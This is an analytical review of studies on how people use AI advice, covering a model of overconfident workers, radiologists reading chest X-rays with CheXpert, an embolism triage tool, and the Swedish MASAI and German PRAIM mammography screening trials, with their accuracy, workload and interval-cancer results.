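The people in these examples know exactly how good their software is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied a worker who doesn't. In their mathematical model, she has *C* hours to spend on projects. Each project takes a fixed time *t*₀ to set up. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *s* is the scale of the AI system and *α* is how much scale helps with this kind of task. She spends time *t* reviewing the output, and if the AI has failed, she fixes it with probability 1 − e^(−*t*). The number of projects that succeed is therefore

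(1 − e^(−*αs* − *t*)) × *C* / (*t* + *t*₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time *t* satisfies *t* + *t*₀ + 1 = e^(*αs* + *t*), where *t*₀ is the time each project takes apart from review, *s* is the AI model's capability, and *α* is how much that capability helps with the worker's task. The best review time falls to zero once *αs* reaches ln(1 + *t*₀). Qi and Wang assume that the worker can see *s*, for instance from the model's version or price, but has to guess *α*, so she reviews too little if her guess is too high.

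Suppose a worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. An hour of review then fixes 63% of the AI's failures. The table shows how many projects succeed when she knows the true value of *α*, when she believes it is three times as high, and when she believes it is a third as high.

| AI's success rate without review | Accurate belief | Overestimates the AI | Underestimates the AI |
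|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

A worker who correctly estimates the AI's success rate always gains from a better AI. A worker who overestimates it gets worse results when the true rate rises from 10% to 20%, and ends up with well below the 31.8 successful projects she would complete by herself. At 20%, she believes that the AI succeeds 49% of the time. She therefore spends about three minutes reviewing each project instead of the optimal 49, and rushes through 96 projects, of which fewer than a quarter succeed. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough. In this example, believing that *α* is twice its true value is enough.

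Underestimating the AI slows the gains but never reverses them. In the table, once the AI succeeds half the time, the best plan is not to review at all, so workers who overestimate it lose nothing and skeptics lose the most. Overestimation, which Qi and Wang warn about, is most dangerous with a mediocre AI, and underestimation does more harm as the AI improves.

An employer that pays for the AI on every project prefers fewer projects and more review than the worker would choose, even when her beliefs about the AI are correct. Overestimating the AI widens this gap. Mild skepticism can narrow it, and Qi and Wang find that correcting workers' slight skepticism may reduce profit.

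The model's weak point is that the worker never learns. In the example, she expects about half of her projects to succeed but fewer than a quarter do, which she would probably notice within a few days. Qi and Wang reply that AI tools change every few months, that their performance varies from task to task, and that people who override a machine often never find out whether it was right. This is convincing where mistakes take a long time to surface, as with a missed tumor or a flaw in a contract, but less so where failure is immediate. The paper contains no experiment. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them, which shows that mistaken beliefs about AI are real, but those beliefs concerned time and not how often the chatbot would be right.

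### Serving customers under pressure

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) tested how people use advice when they are busy. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers, who arrived at random times and waited in line. For each customer, a participant saw the customer's ratings of four jokes, from −10 to 10, and chose which of eight other jokes the customer would like best. Some participants could click a button to see the choice of an algorithm that used the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes.

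Snyder and colleagues varied how fast customers arrived and whether participants had a superior algorithm, an inferior one or none. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* gives the sample as roughly 400 people. The experiment had five five-minute rounds, and under high load a customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Participants were paid for both the customer's rating of the joke and speed, which included the customer's time in line. For example, a participant earned 16 cents when a customer waited 23.5 seconds and rated the joke 6.5.

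Participants were more willing to follow the algorithm when it was better and when customers arrived faster. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the superior one made better recommendations, while those with the inferior one made slightly worse recommendations. Customers got through faster than without an algorithm only when the algorithm was superior and customers arrived at the higher rate, although participants in every group would have earned more by working faster. In the other groups, people who consulted the algorithm still spent time deciding whether to agree with it.

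The participants who sped up were especially fast in the later rounds, when they increasingly accepted the algorithm's choice by default. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), an earlier version of the research, also found that the effect of load on reliance grew over time, as busy participants served more customers and gained more experience with the algorithm. Overall, participants relied on the algorithm very little, even though relying on it improved their performance. Describing its benefits in abstract terms made them rely on it more.

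These results fit Qi and Wang's skeptical worker better than their overconfident one. They also suggest that people can learn how good a machine is if they use it often and soon see the results. The screen showed participants their earnings from the previous customer, which is much faster feedback than most professionals get.

### Do busy people work harder when a machine advises them?

The experiment comes close to testing the two-state model's most surprising prediction, that advice can make a busy person work harder, because it varied both the pressure and the advice and measured time. The busiest participants became faster when they had the best advice, but they seem more like the model's doctor who simply follows the machine than the busy doctor who works harder. The busy doctor works harder with advice because she would have skipped the examination if she were alone, whereas the joke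 task gave people no obvious answer to fall back on except the algorithm's choice.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI assistance always reduced effort but did not always save time. This matches what Yu and colleagues found when they randomly assigned people to a chatbot. Neither result is specific to people who were short of time.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants identified images with help from an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. When the experimenter made them more concerned about how they would look to others, they followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often and replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. This lowered their accuracy, but they did not spend significantly longer on these decisions, so there was no measurable change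 in effort. Extra effort brought little benefit on this task, since faster answers tended to be better.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes two more experiments from *Management Science*. Greiner and colleagues asked people to estimate Airbnb prices, with or without an algorithm's advice, and varied how they were paid. Performance-based pay increased both effort and reliance on the advice. In rational inattention, raising the stakes has the same effect as making attention easier, so varying pay is another way to change how much effort people make. However, this finding doesn't test the prediction, which is about how advice affects effort. Beer and colleagues found that automating part of a shared task raised the number of projects completed but made the remaining human workers less productive. The drop was larger among workers who cared about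 how their performance affected a coworker's pay. With a machine as their partner, they had no coworker to let down, and none of the mathematical models above includes this reason for weaker effort.

No experiment here tests the prediction directly. A good test would use a condition rare enough that busy people tend to assume it is absent. It would give the same cases, with and without advice, to people with plenty of time and people with very little, and measure their effort on each case. If the model is right, advice should increase effort among the busy people who had been skipping cases, almost entirely on the cases the machine flags.

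## Radiologists reading chest scans with AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues measured the accuracy and reading time of 227 professional radiologists doing their ordinary kind of work, with and without AI predictions. The software was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions slowed them by about 4% and didn't improve their accuracy on average. Nobody was under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether busy people work harder when they are given AI predictions. Agarwal and colleagues first released these findings in 2023 and revised the paper in August 2026.

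### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. They always saw the image, and sometimes also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. These four conditions let the researchers measure the effect of each kind of information separately.

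The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but did not mark anything on the image. The radiologists reported their own probabilities with a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The expert panel judged these present about 15% of the time.

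Recruiting radiologists is expensive, so each one worked under all four conditions. One group of 159 each read scans from 60 patients, 15 per condition, and saw each patient only once. This design compares the conditions fairly but doesn't show how a prediction changes a radiologist's view of a particular patient. To measure that, another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' scans four times, once per condition, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read scans from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. This order kept memories of the predictions from affecting the readings without AI, but a second reading may be better or faster for other reasons. The effects on accuracy were similar in all three groups.

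Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer questions about it correctly. Only 16% said afterward that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference.

### More time, but no gain in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. They measured how often the AI and each radiologist gave the sick patient the higher probability of having it. Guessing would score 50%. The AI scored 85% and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates scored 88%, so using both could be more accurate than using the AI alone.

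The radiologists didn't get that gain. The table shows how each kind of information changed the gap between their reported probability and the panel's verdict (100% for present, 0% for absent). It also shows the change in reading time, excluding the 35 radiologists who always read with the AI second.

| Added to the X-ray | Average gap from the panel's verdict | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.6 points | 154.3 seconds |
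| AI predictions | 0.3 points larger, indistinguishable from no change | 5.9 seconds longer |
| Clinical history | 0.9 points smaller | 8.1 seconds longer |

The AI predictions and the patient history both took time to use, but only the history made the radiologists more accurate. Their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they did not ignore it. Using the AI added six seconds per patient, which is not long, and some of that may be the time it takes to read the numbers. But an employer who bought such software to speed up reading would have lost a little time instead.

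The measured times include reporting probabilities for many conditions, which radiologists do not do when they write up an X-ray in a hospital. The percentage change is therefore more informative than the number of seconds.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on the standard they are judged against. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. When they kept the panel but left out cases where its average was close to 50%, the AI beat 61%. The finding that the predictions brought little benefit depends less on the standard, since their average effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a worsening of 1.9 points across the alternatives.

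### Where the predictions helped and where they hurt

The average effect is close to zero because gains on some cases canceled losses on others. The radiologists' estimates improved when the AI gave a probability below 20%, but when it gave one of roughly 20% to 60%, their estimates got worse and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Few X-rays had higher predictions, so the effect above 60% is uncertain.

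The radiologists' own confidence also mattered. The predictions helped on cases where a radiologist working alone had been unsure, and hurt on cases where she had been confident that the condition was absent. Some of this pattern might have appeared even without the AI, because people who read the same X-ray twice rarely give the same answer, and an unusually uncertain answer tends to be followed by a better one. Grouping cases by the AI's confidence avoids this problem, because the AI's prediction for an image never changes.

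Average performance could have improved without better software. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

### Counting the same evidence twice

They describe a radiologist's belief in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the condition is present. In the version of their model that fits best,

log odds with the AI = *b* × log(AI's odds / average patient's odds) + *d* × log odds without the AI

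The first term represents the AI's prediction as new evidence. It raises the radiologist's estimate when the prediction is above the average patient's risk and lowers it when the prediction is below. Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would have weights *b* and *d* both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so the radiologists showed automation neglect, giving the AI much too little weight compared with their own judgment.

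The other mistake, called correlation neglect, is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own estimate. Both are based on the same image, so her estimate already reflects much of what the AI has found.

A hypothetical example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, and 40% of patients with that kind of shadow have the condition. The patient's history cuts the odds by a factor of six, so she estimates 10%. The AI predicts 40% from the same shadow, without using the history, so she has no reason to change her estimate. In another case, she estimates 50% and the AI predicts 2% because of details she overlooked, which are entirely new evidence to her.

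| | Her estimate alone | AI's prediction | Correct estimate | If she treats the AI as independent and gives it full weight | With the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI saw the same shadow | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 17% |
| The AI saw something new | 50% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 36% |

In the first case, the AI's 40% looks like a warning because it is well above 15%. She counts the shadow twice and ends up further from the truth than if she had never seen the prediction. Giving the AI too little weight limits her error here, since full weight would have taken her estimate to 30%. In the second case, the low weight makes her estimate less accurate. Training radiologists simply to trust the AI more would help with some patients and harm others.

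This explains why middling predictions made the radiologists' decisions worse. When the AI gave a probability of 20% to 60%, they raised their estimates, although on average they should have lowered them, given what they had already seen in the image. Automation neglect alone could not have caused this. A person who only underweights good evidence adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision she changes is one she should change.

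The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, but they tested it in several ways. In one test, they corrected the radiologists' reported probabilities to match how often the condition was present. The two weights were then almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgment, but the model with double-counting still fitted better than the alternatives.

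The researchers conclude that radiologists who reasoned correctly would not have done worse with the AI on any range of predictions. This assumes that they examined the image as carefully with the AI as without it. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, a doctor who reasons perfectly may stop looking after a reassuring prediction and do slightly worse on those cases. That is unlikely to explain the worse results here, because the radiologists improved after the most reassuring predictions and spent more time overall.

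About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions than without them. Later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but those who judged their own accuracy well tended to gain more.

### When an overlapping AI is worth consulting

The harm from double-counting depends on how much of the AI's evidence the doctor already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows this mathematically for a person who estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumor. In this analysis, the person knows how reliable the AI is and gives it full weight, but wrongly treats its evidence as independent of their own.

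Let *g* be the strength of what anyone would know beforehand, *h* the strength of the doctor's own evidence, and *a* the strength of the AI's. Strength here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let *r* be the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. The average squared errors are

doctor alone: 1 / (*g* + *h*)

AI alone: 1 / (*g* + *a*)

doctor with the AI: 1 / *T* + 2*ra* / *T*², where *T* = *g* + *h* + *a*

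If the evidence were independent, *r* would be 0 and the last formula would reduce to 1/*T*. Overlap in the evidence adds the extra term. Part of that term is unavoidable, because repeated evidence adds less information than new evidence, and the rest comes from counting the repeated evidence twice.

Suppose *g* and *h* are both 1 and the doctor already has two thirds of the AI's evidence. The table gives the average squared error, so lower values are better.

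| Strength of the AI | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with the AI, double-counting | Doctor with the AI, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

A weak AI makes this doctor slightly worse. Once the AI's strength passes 0.67, she does better with it than without it. Above about 1.11, the AI does better alone than she does with it, even though she has evidence it lacks. A doctor who combined the evidence correctly would beat the AI alone in every row, so leaving this doctor out helps only because she combines the evidence incorrectly.

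Amin and colleagues prove that the pattern depends on how much the doctor's evidence overlaps with the AI's. If the doctor already has less than half of the AI's evidence, advice always improves her estimates. With the strengths above, if she has more than three quarters of it, one of them alone always does better than the two together. They also find that if people never learn to use AI better, a strong enough AI will eventually do best alone.

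Unlike the doctor in this model, the radiologists gave the AI only about a quarter of full weight, which limits both the benefit and the harm. Amin and colleagues did not measure the overlap in any real task, so their thresholds don't show where chest X-rays fall. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

### The radiologist or the AI, but rarely both

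Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements to work out whether the radiologist alone, the AI alone, or the radiologist with the AI should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10, about what they paid per patient, and that the AI's prediction is free. They varied the cost of missing a condition.

When scans are checked for cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed case costs less than $100, because paying a radiologist isn't worthwhile. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, but never more than 51%, and they should decide most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the rest alone.

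When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, its prediction helped the radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When it was uncertain, the radiologists did better without it. Since the predictions also saved no reading time, showing them to a radiologist was rarely the best option. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would have them use the AI's predictions far more often.

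The most accurate plan would cut the cost of radiologists' time by $4.90 per patient, or about half, and also reduce serious errors. The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. The calculation treats one condition at a time, but a radiologist checks a chest X-ray for many. If the AI finds no problem in the lungs but someone still has to check the heart and ribs, most of the work remains. The plan also relies on the panel's standard, under which the AI looked unusually good. Radiologists who know they get only the cases that were difficult for the AI may also read them differently.

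### Five years in a hospital system

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists at a large academic health system who had access to an AI tool for up to five years, whereas people in an experiment use an unfamiliar tool for a few sessions. The tool checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. A radiologist has to search hundreds of cross-sectional images from a single scan to find one.

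The health system introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays an orange alert and highlights the suspicious region. The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024.

In the tool's first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly leveled off. When the tool found no clot, radiologists disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Each radiologist read an average of 5.3 of these scans per month before the tool and 10.4 after it. The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis barely changed, at 3.57 hours before and 3.72 hours after.

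Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made the workflow more efficient, because each radiologist handled more scans without delaying the diagnosis. But their figures are also consistent with no gain in efficiency.

### Why 3.6 hours is not reading time

The total time is measured from when a doctor orders the scan, so it includes the wait for the scanner, the scan itself and the wait for a radiologist to open it. Reading is a small part of this total. For a typical radiologist after the rollout, the time from starting a draft report to signing it was 14.7 minutes. Even if the tool had halved that stage from about 29 minutes, the total would have fallen by only about 15 minutes out of more than 210, and a slightly longer wait for the scanner could have offset that.

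The measurements of the reading stage come from the tool's own records, so the researchers have no equivalent data from before the rollout, and the effect on reading time is unknown. The tool could also rarely have sped up the queue, because the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of the cases before the alert arrived.

For patients diagnosed with a clot, the time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute this to longer review of flagged scans. But the 23-minute increase is more than the typical radiologist spends on the whole report after starting a draft, so longer review probably doesn't explain most of it.

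The doubling of scans per radiologist is also weaker evidence than it looks. The number of radiologists who signed reports on these scans fell from 309 before the tool was introduced to 187 afterward, so fewer people were sharing the work. Staffing changes unrelated to AI may explain that drop. Monthly scans were also increasing long before the tool was introduced, from about 300 in 2013 to 900 in 2020. Ten scans a month is a small part of most radiologists' jobs, and the figures don't show whether the same people had more or less work overall.

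Patient deaths within a year stayed at about 12%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference too large to be chance. The paper nevertheless describes deaths as roughly unchanged. Neither figure is good evidence of whether the tool was safe or harmful, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a much larger share of emergency patients. The researchers plan to use the staggered rollout to estimate the tool's effects on patients.

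### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned how good the tool was, since they could see what happened to patients whose clots they had doubted. Or they may have become used to agreeing with it and checked less carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention that worries about liability may have made radiologists reluctant to overrule an alert.

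These explanations have very different consequences. The tool flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans. Radiologists would dismiss 32 of those flags if they rejected 30%, but only 13 if they rejected 12%, so 19 more patients would get a diagnosis. If those patients have clots, the change may save lives, because untreated clots are often fatal, but if they don't, they may take blood thinners they don't need.

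The study can't show which, because its only record of whether a patient had a clot is the radiologist's report. If a radiologist starts accepting flags they would once have rejected, the recorded diagnoses change too. To settle the question, independent experts would need to review flagged scans from the early and later years without seeing the tool's result.

Repeat scans help only a little in judging whether the radiologist or the tool was right. When a radiologist had rejected the tool's flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed on the later scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These percentages appear to be based on about 26 people. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans, so the later result doesn't prove which reading of the first scan was correct.

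The radiologists' use of the alerts is suggestive but also inconclusive. The tool recorded how often they moved the cursor over the highlighted image before signing. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of the alerts accepted 91% of the flagged clots. Those who did it least often (8%) and most often (45%) both accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think both of these groups were skeptical, but that the first may have been bypassing the tool while the second examined its evidence closely. It is therefore hard to tell from acceptance rates alone how carefully someone checked.

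Among the most skeptical radiologists, at the 95th percentile, the rejection rate for AI predictions fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% two years later, then rose to about 50% by year five. This could mean that some radiologists deferred too much and later corrected themselves, but the most skeptical group may not have included the same people each year.

An experiment can show automation bias more clearly because the researchers know which alerts are false. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had a false mark.

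The three least experienced readers were the most affected. Without the AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm at 63% of the falsely marked places. With it, that fell to 23%, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan at those places rose from 9 to 21. Some of the extra work therefore passed to the people who would do the scans. The same readers also found every true aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it. The three most experienced readers were just as certain about the falsely marked places with the AI as without it.

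Unlike the chest radiologists, all three groups read faster with the AI, and the average time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. One likely reason is that this software marked a location, which shortens the search, whereas CheXpert only gave a number. Kim and colleagues also told the readers to look at the marks first. But every scan had at least one mark, so the result does not show how long people would take to read unmarked scans, which are most of what they see on a normal day.

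### Burnout

How tiring the job is may matter more to radiologists than a few seconds saved or lost per scan. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* reports a survey of 6,726 radiologists in China. Burnout was more common among those who used AI (42.9%) than those who did not (37.3%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points (40.9% against 38.6%).

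By contrast, a second Chinese survey found that radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which reviews both surveys. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?*, Cologne radiologists Nedim Beste and Thomas Dratsch say they know of no other published studies that directly test the link between AI use and burnout.

Both surveys collected answers at a single point in time, so neither can show what AI caused. AI could look harmful if overstretched departments are quicker to buy it, and long use could look protective if radiologists who burn out leave. In the first survey, AI use was associated with the greatest additional risk among radiologists who had a high workload or were reluctant to accept the technology. This is a reason to measure workload and acceptance before and after a hospital introduces AI.

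## Breast cancer screening with AI triage

The radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI still read every image, so the software could save time only by making each reading faster. AI could save more time in breast screening, because most European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened has breast cancer. If software can pick out the low-risk mammograms and only one radiologist reads each of those, the program needs little more than half as many readings.

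In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI triage cut readings by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers. The trial is the strongest evidence that AI can make people more accurate while reducing their work. But the researchers counted readings rather than hours, and reading mammograms is only a small part of what breast radiologists do.

### How the Swedish trial worked

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in southwest Sweden. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to ordinary double reading or reading with AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

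In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists displayed only after reading the images without them. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

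In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure about a case could refer it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose the group, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

The main danger was that a single reader would miss cancers a second would have caught. The researchers therefore planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, so the trial continued. They also break down the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

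| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 85% of the cancers were in the 7% of examinations that scored 10. Someone reading 50 low-risk examinations an hour would find one cancer in about 100 hours, so a second reader of those examinations would add very little. But the table includes only the cancers that radiologists found. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, and a low score gives the radiologist reason to expect nothing. The researchers had to wait two years to find out how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

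### More cancers from fewer readings

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the results of that follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The follow-up covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

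| | With AI | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

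Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at screening than those without it (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, but false positives rose by only seven. They also did 48,444 fewer readings, counting those at consensus meetings, so the work had not just moved there. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and refer more cases to these meetings, but the number of referrals hardly changed.

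Workload fell because only about 8% of examinations in the AI group had a second reader. The reason accuracy improved is less clear, because the trial introduced the scores and the marks together. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, who should dismiss harmless findings more readily when they know an examination is low-risk and be slower to clear it when they know it is high-risk. This resembles the two-state model, in which advice directs a busy doctor's attention to the few cases that need it.

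Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whom the software placed in the riskiest 1%. It put 490 of the first 40,000 women in the AI group in this category. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 as well would have raised the group's total recalls by about a third.

The same team read all the images at one hospital unit, using one AI program and one manufacturer's X-ray machines. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards. A screening program with less experienced readers might not get the same results from single reading.

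### What the interval cancers show

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help patients. Some of the extra cancers might have been just as treatable at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening helps, because they tend to be more aggressive and include the cancers that radiologists missed. But many were not visible earlier. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20 to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

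The MASAI trial tested non-inferiority, which means the researchers chose in advance the largest worsening they would accept and then checked whether the data ruled out anything worse. They set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper bound of 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20, screening with AI met the criterion for non-inferiority.

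Double reading resulted in 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. Based on the confidence interval, screening with AI could plausibly result in anywhere from about 62 fewer to 32 more. The trial is good evidence against a large increase, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers or that the two methods are equally good. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial but overstates the evidence for the method.

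The size of the margin is also a value judgment. Lång and colleagues chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against the reading work that AI would save. A program with plenty of radiologists has less to gain from saving work, so it could reasonably demand a smaller margin.

Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers present them as descriptive results, not as statistical tests.

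Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. The rise is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, but by the end of the follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Apart from chance, the extra cancers must be ones that double reading would have left until a later screening, or that would never have come to light. Earlier detection may save lives, but finding a cancer that would never have come to light is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity calculations still include overdiagnosed cancers as correct detections.

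The types of cancer found suggest that many of the extra detections were useful. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help show how useful the extra detections were, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer left to find.

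A larger trial could also measure interval cancers more precisely. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Half a million screenings in Germany

The German PRAIM study is larger than MASAI and took place under more ordinary conditions, but its radiologists chose when to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 screenings by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the design did not reduce the number of readings.

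The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the AI viewer. Some radiologists used that viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for which radiologists read each examination and whether the software had tagged it normal.

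| Per 1,000 women | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls were slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance. The adjustment matters a great deal because without it, the AI group had noticeably more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, including a comparison using a placebo instead of the AI, which showed almost no effect, as it should. Still, radiologists may have had reasons for opening the AI viewer that the records don't show, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But it does reduce the likelihood that MASAI's result was peculiar to one Swedish hospital.

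About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers did not yet have figures for interval cancers, so overdiagnosis is a more serious concern here than in MASAI.

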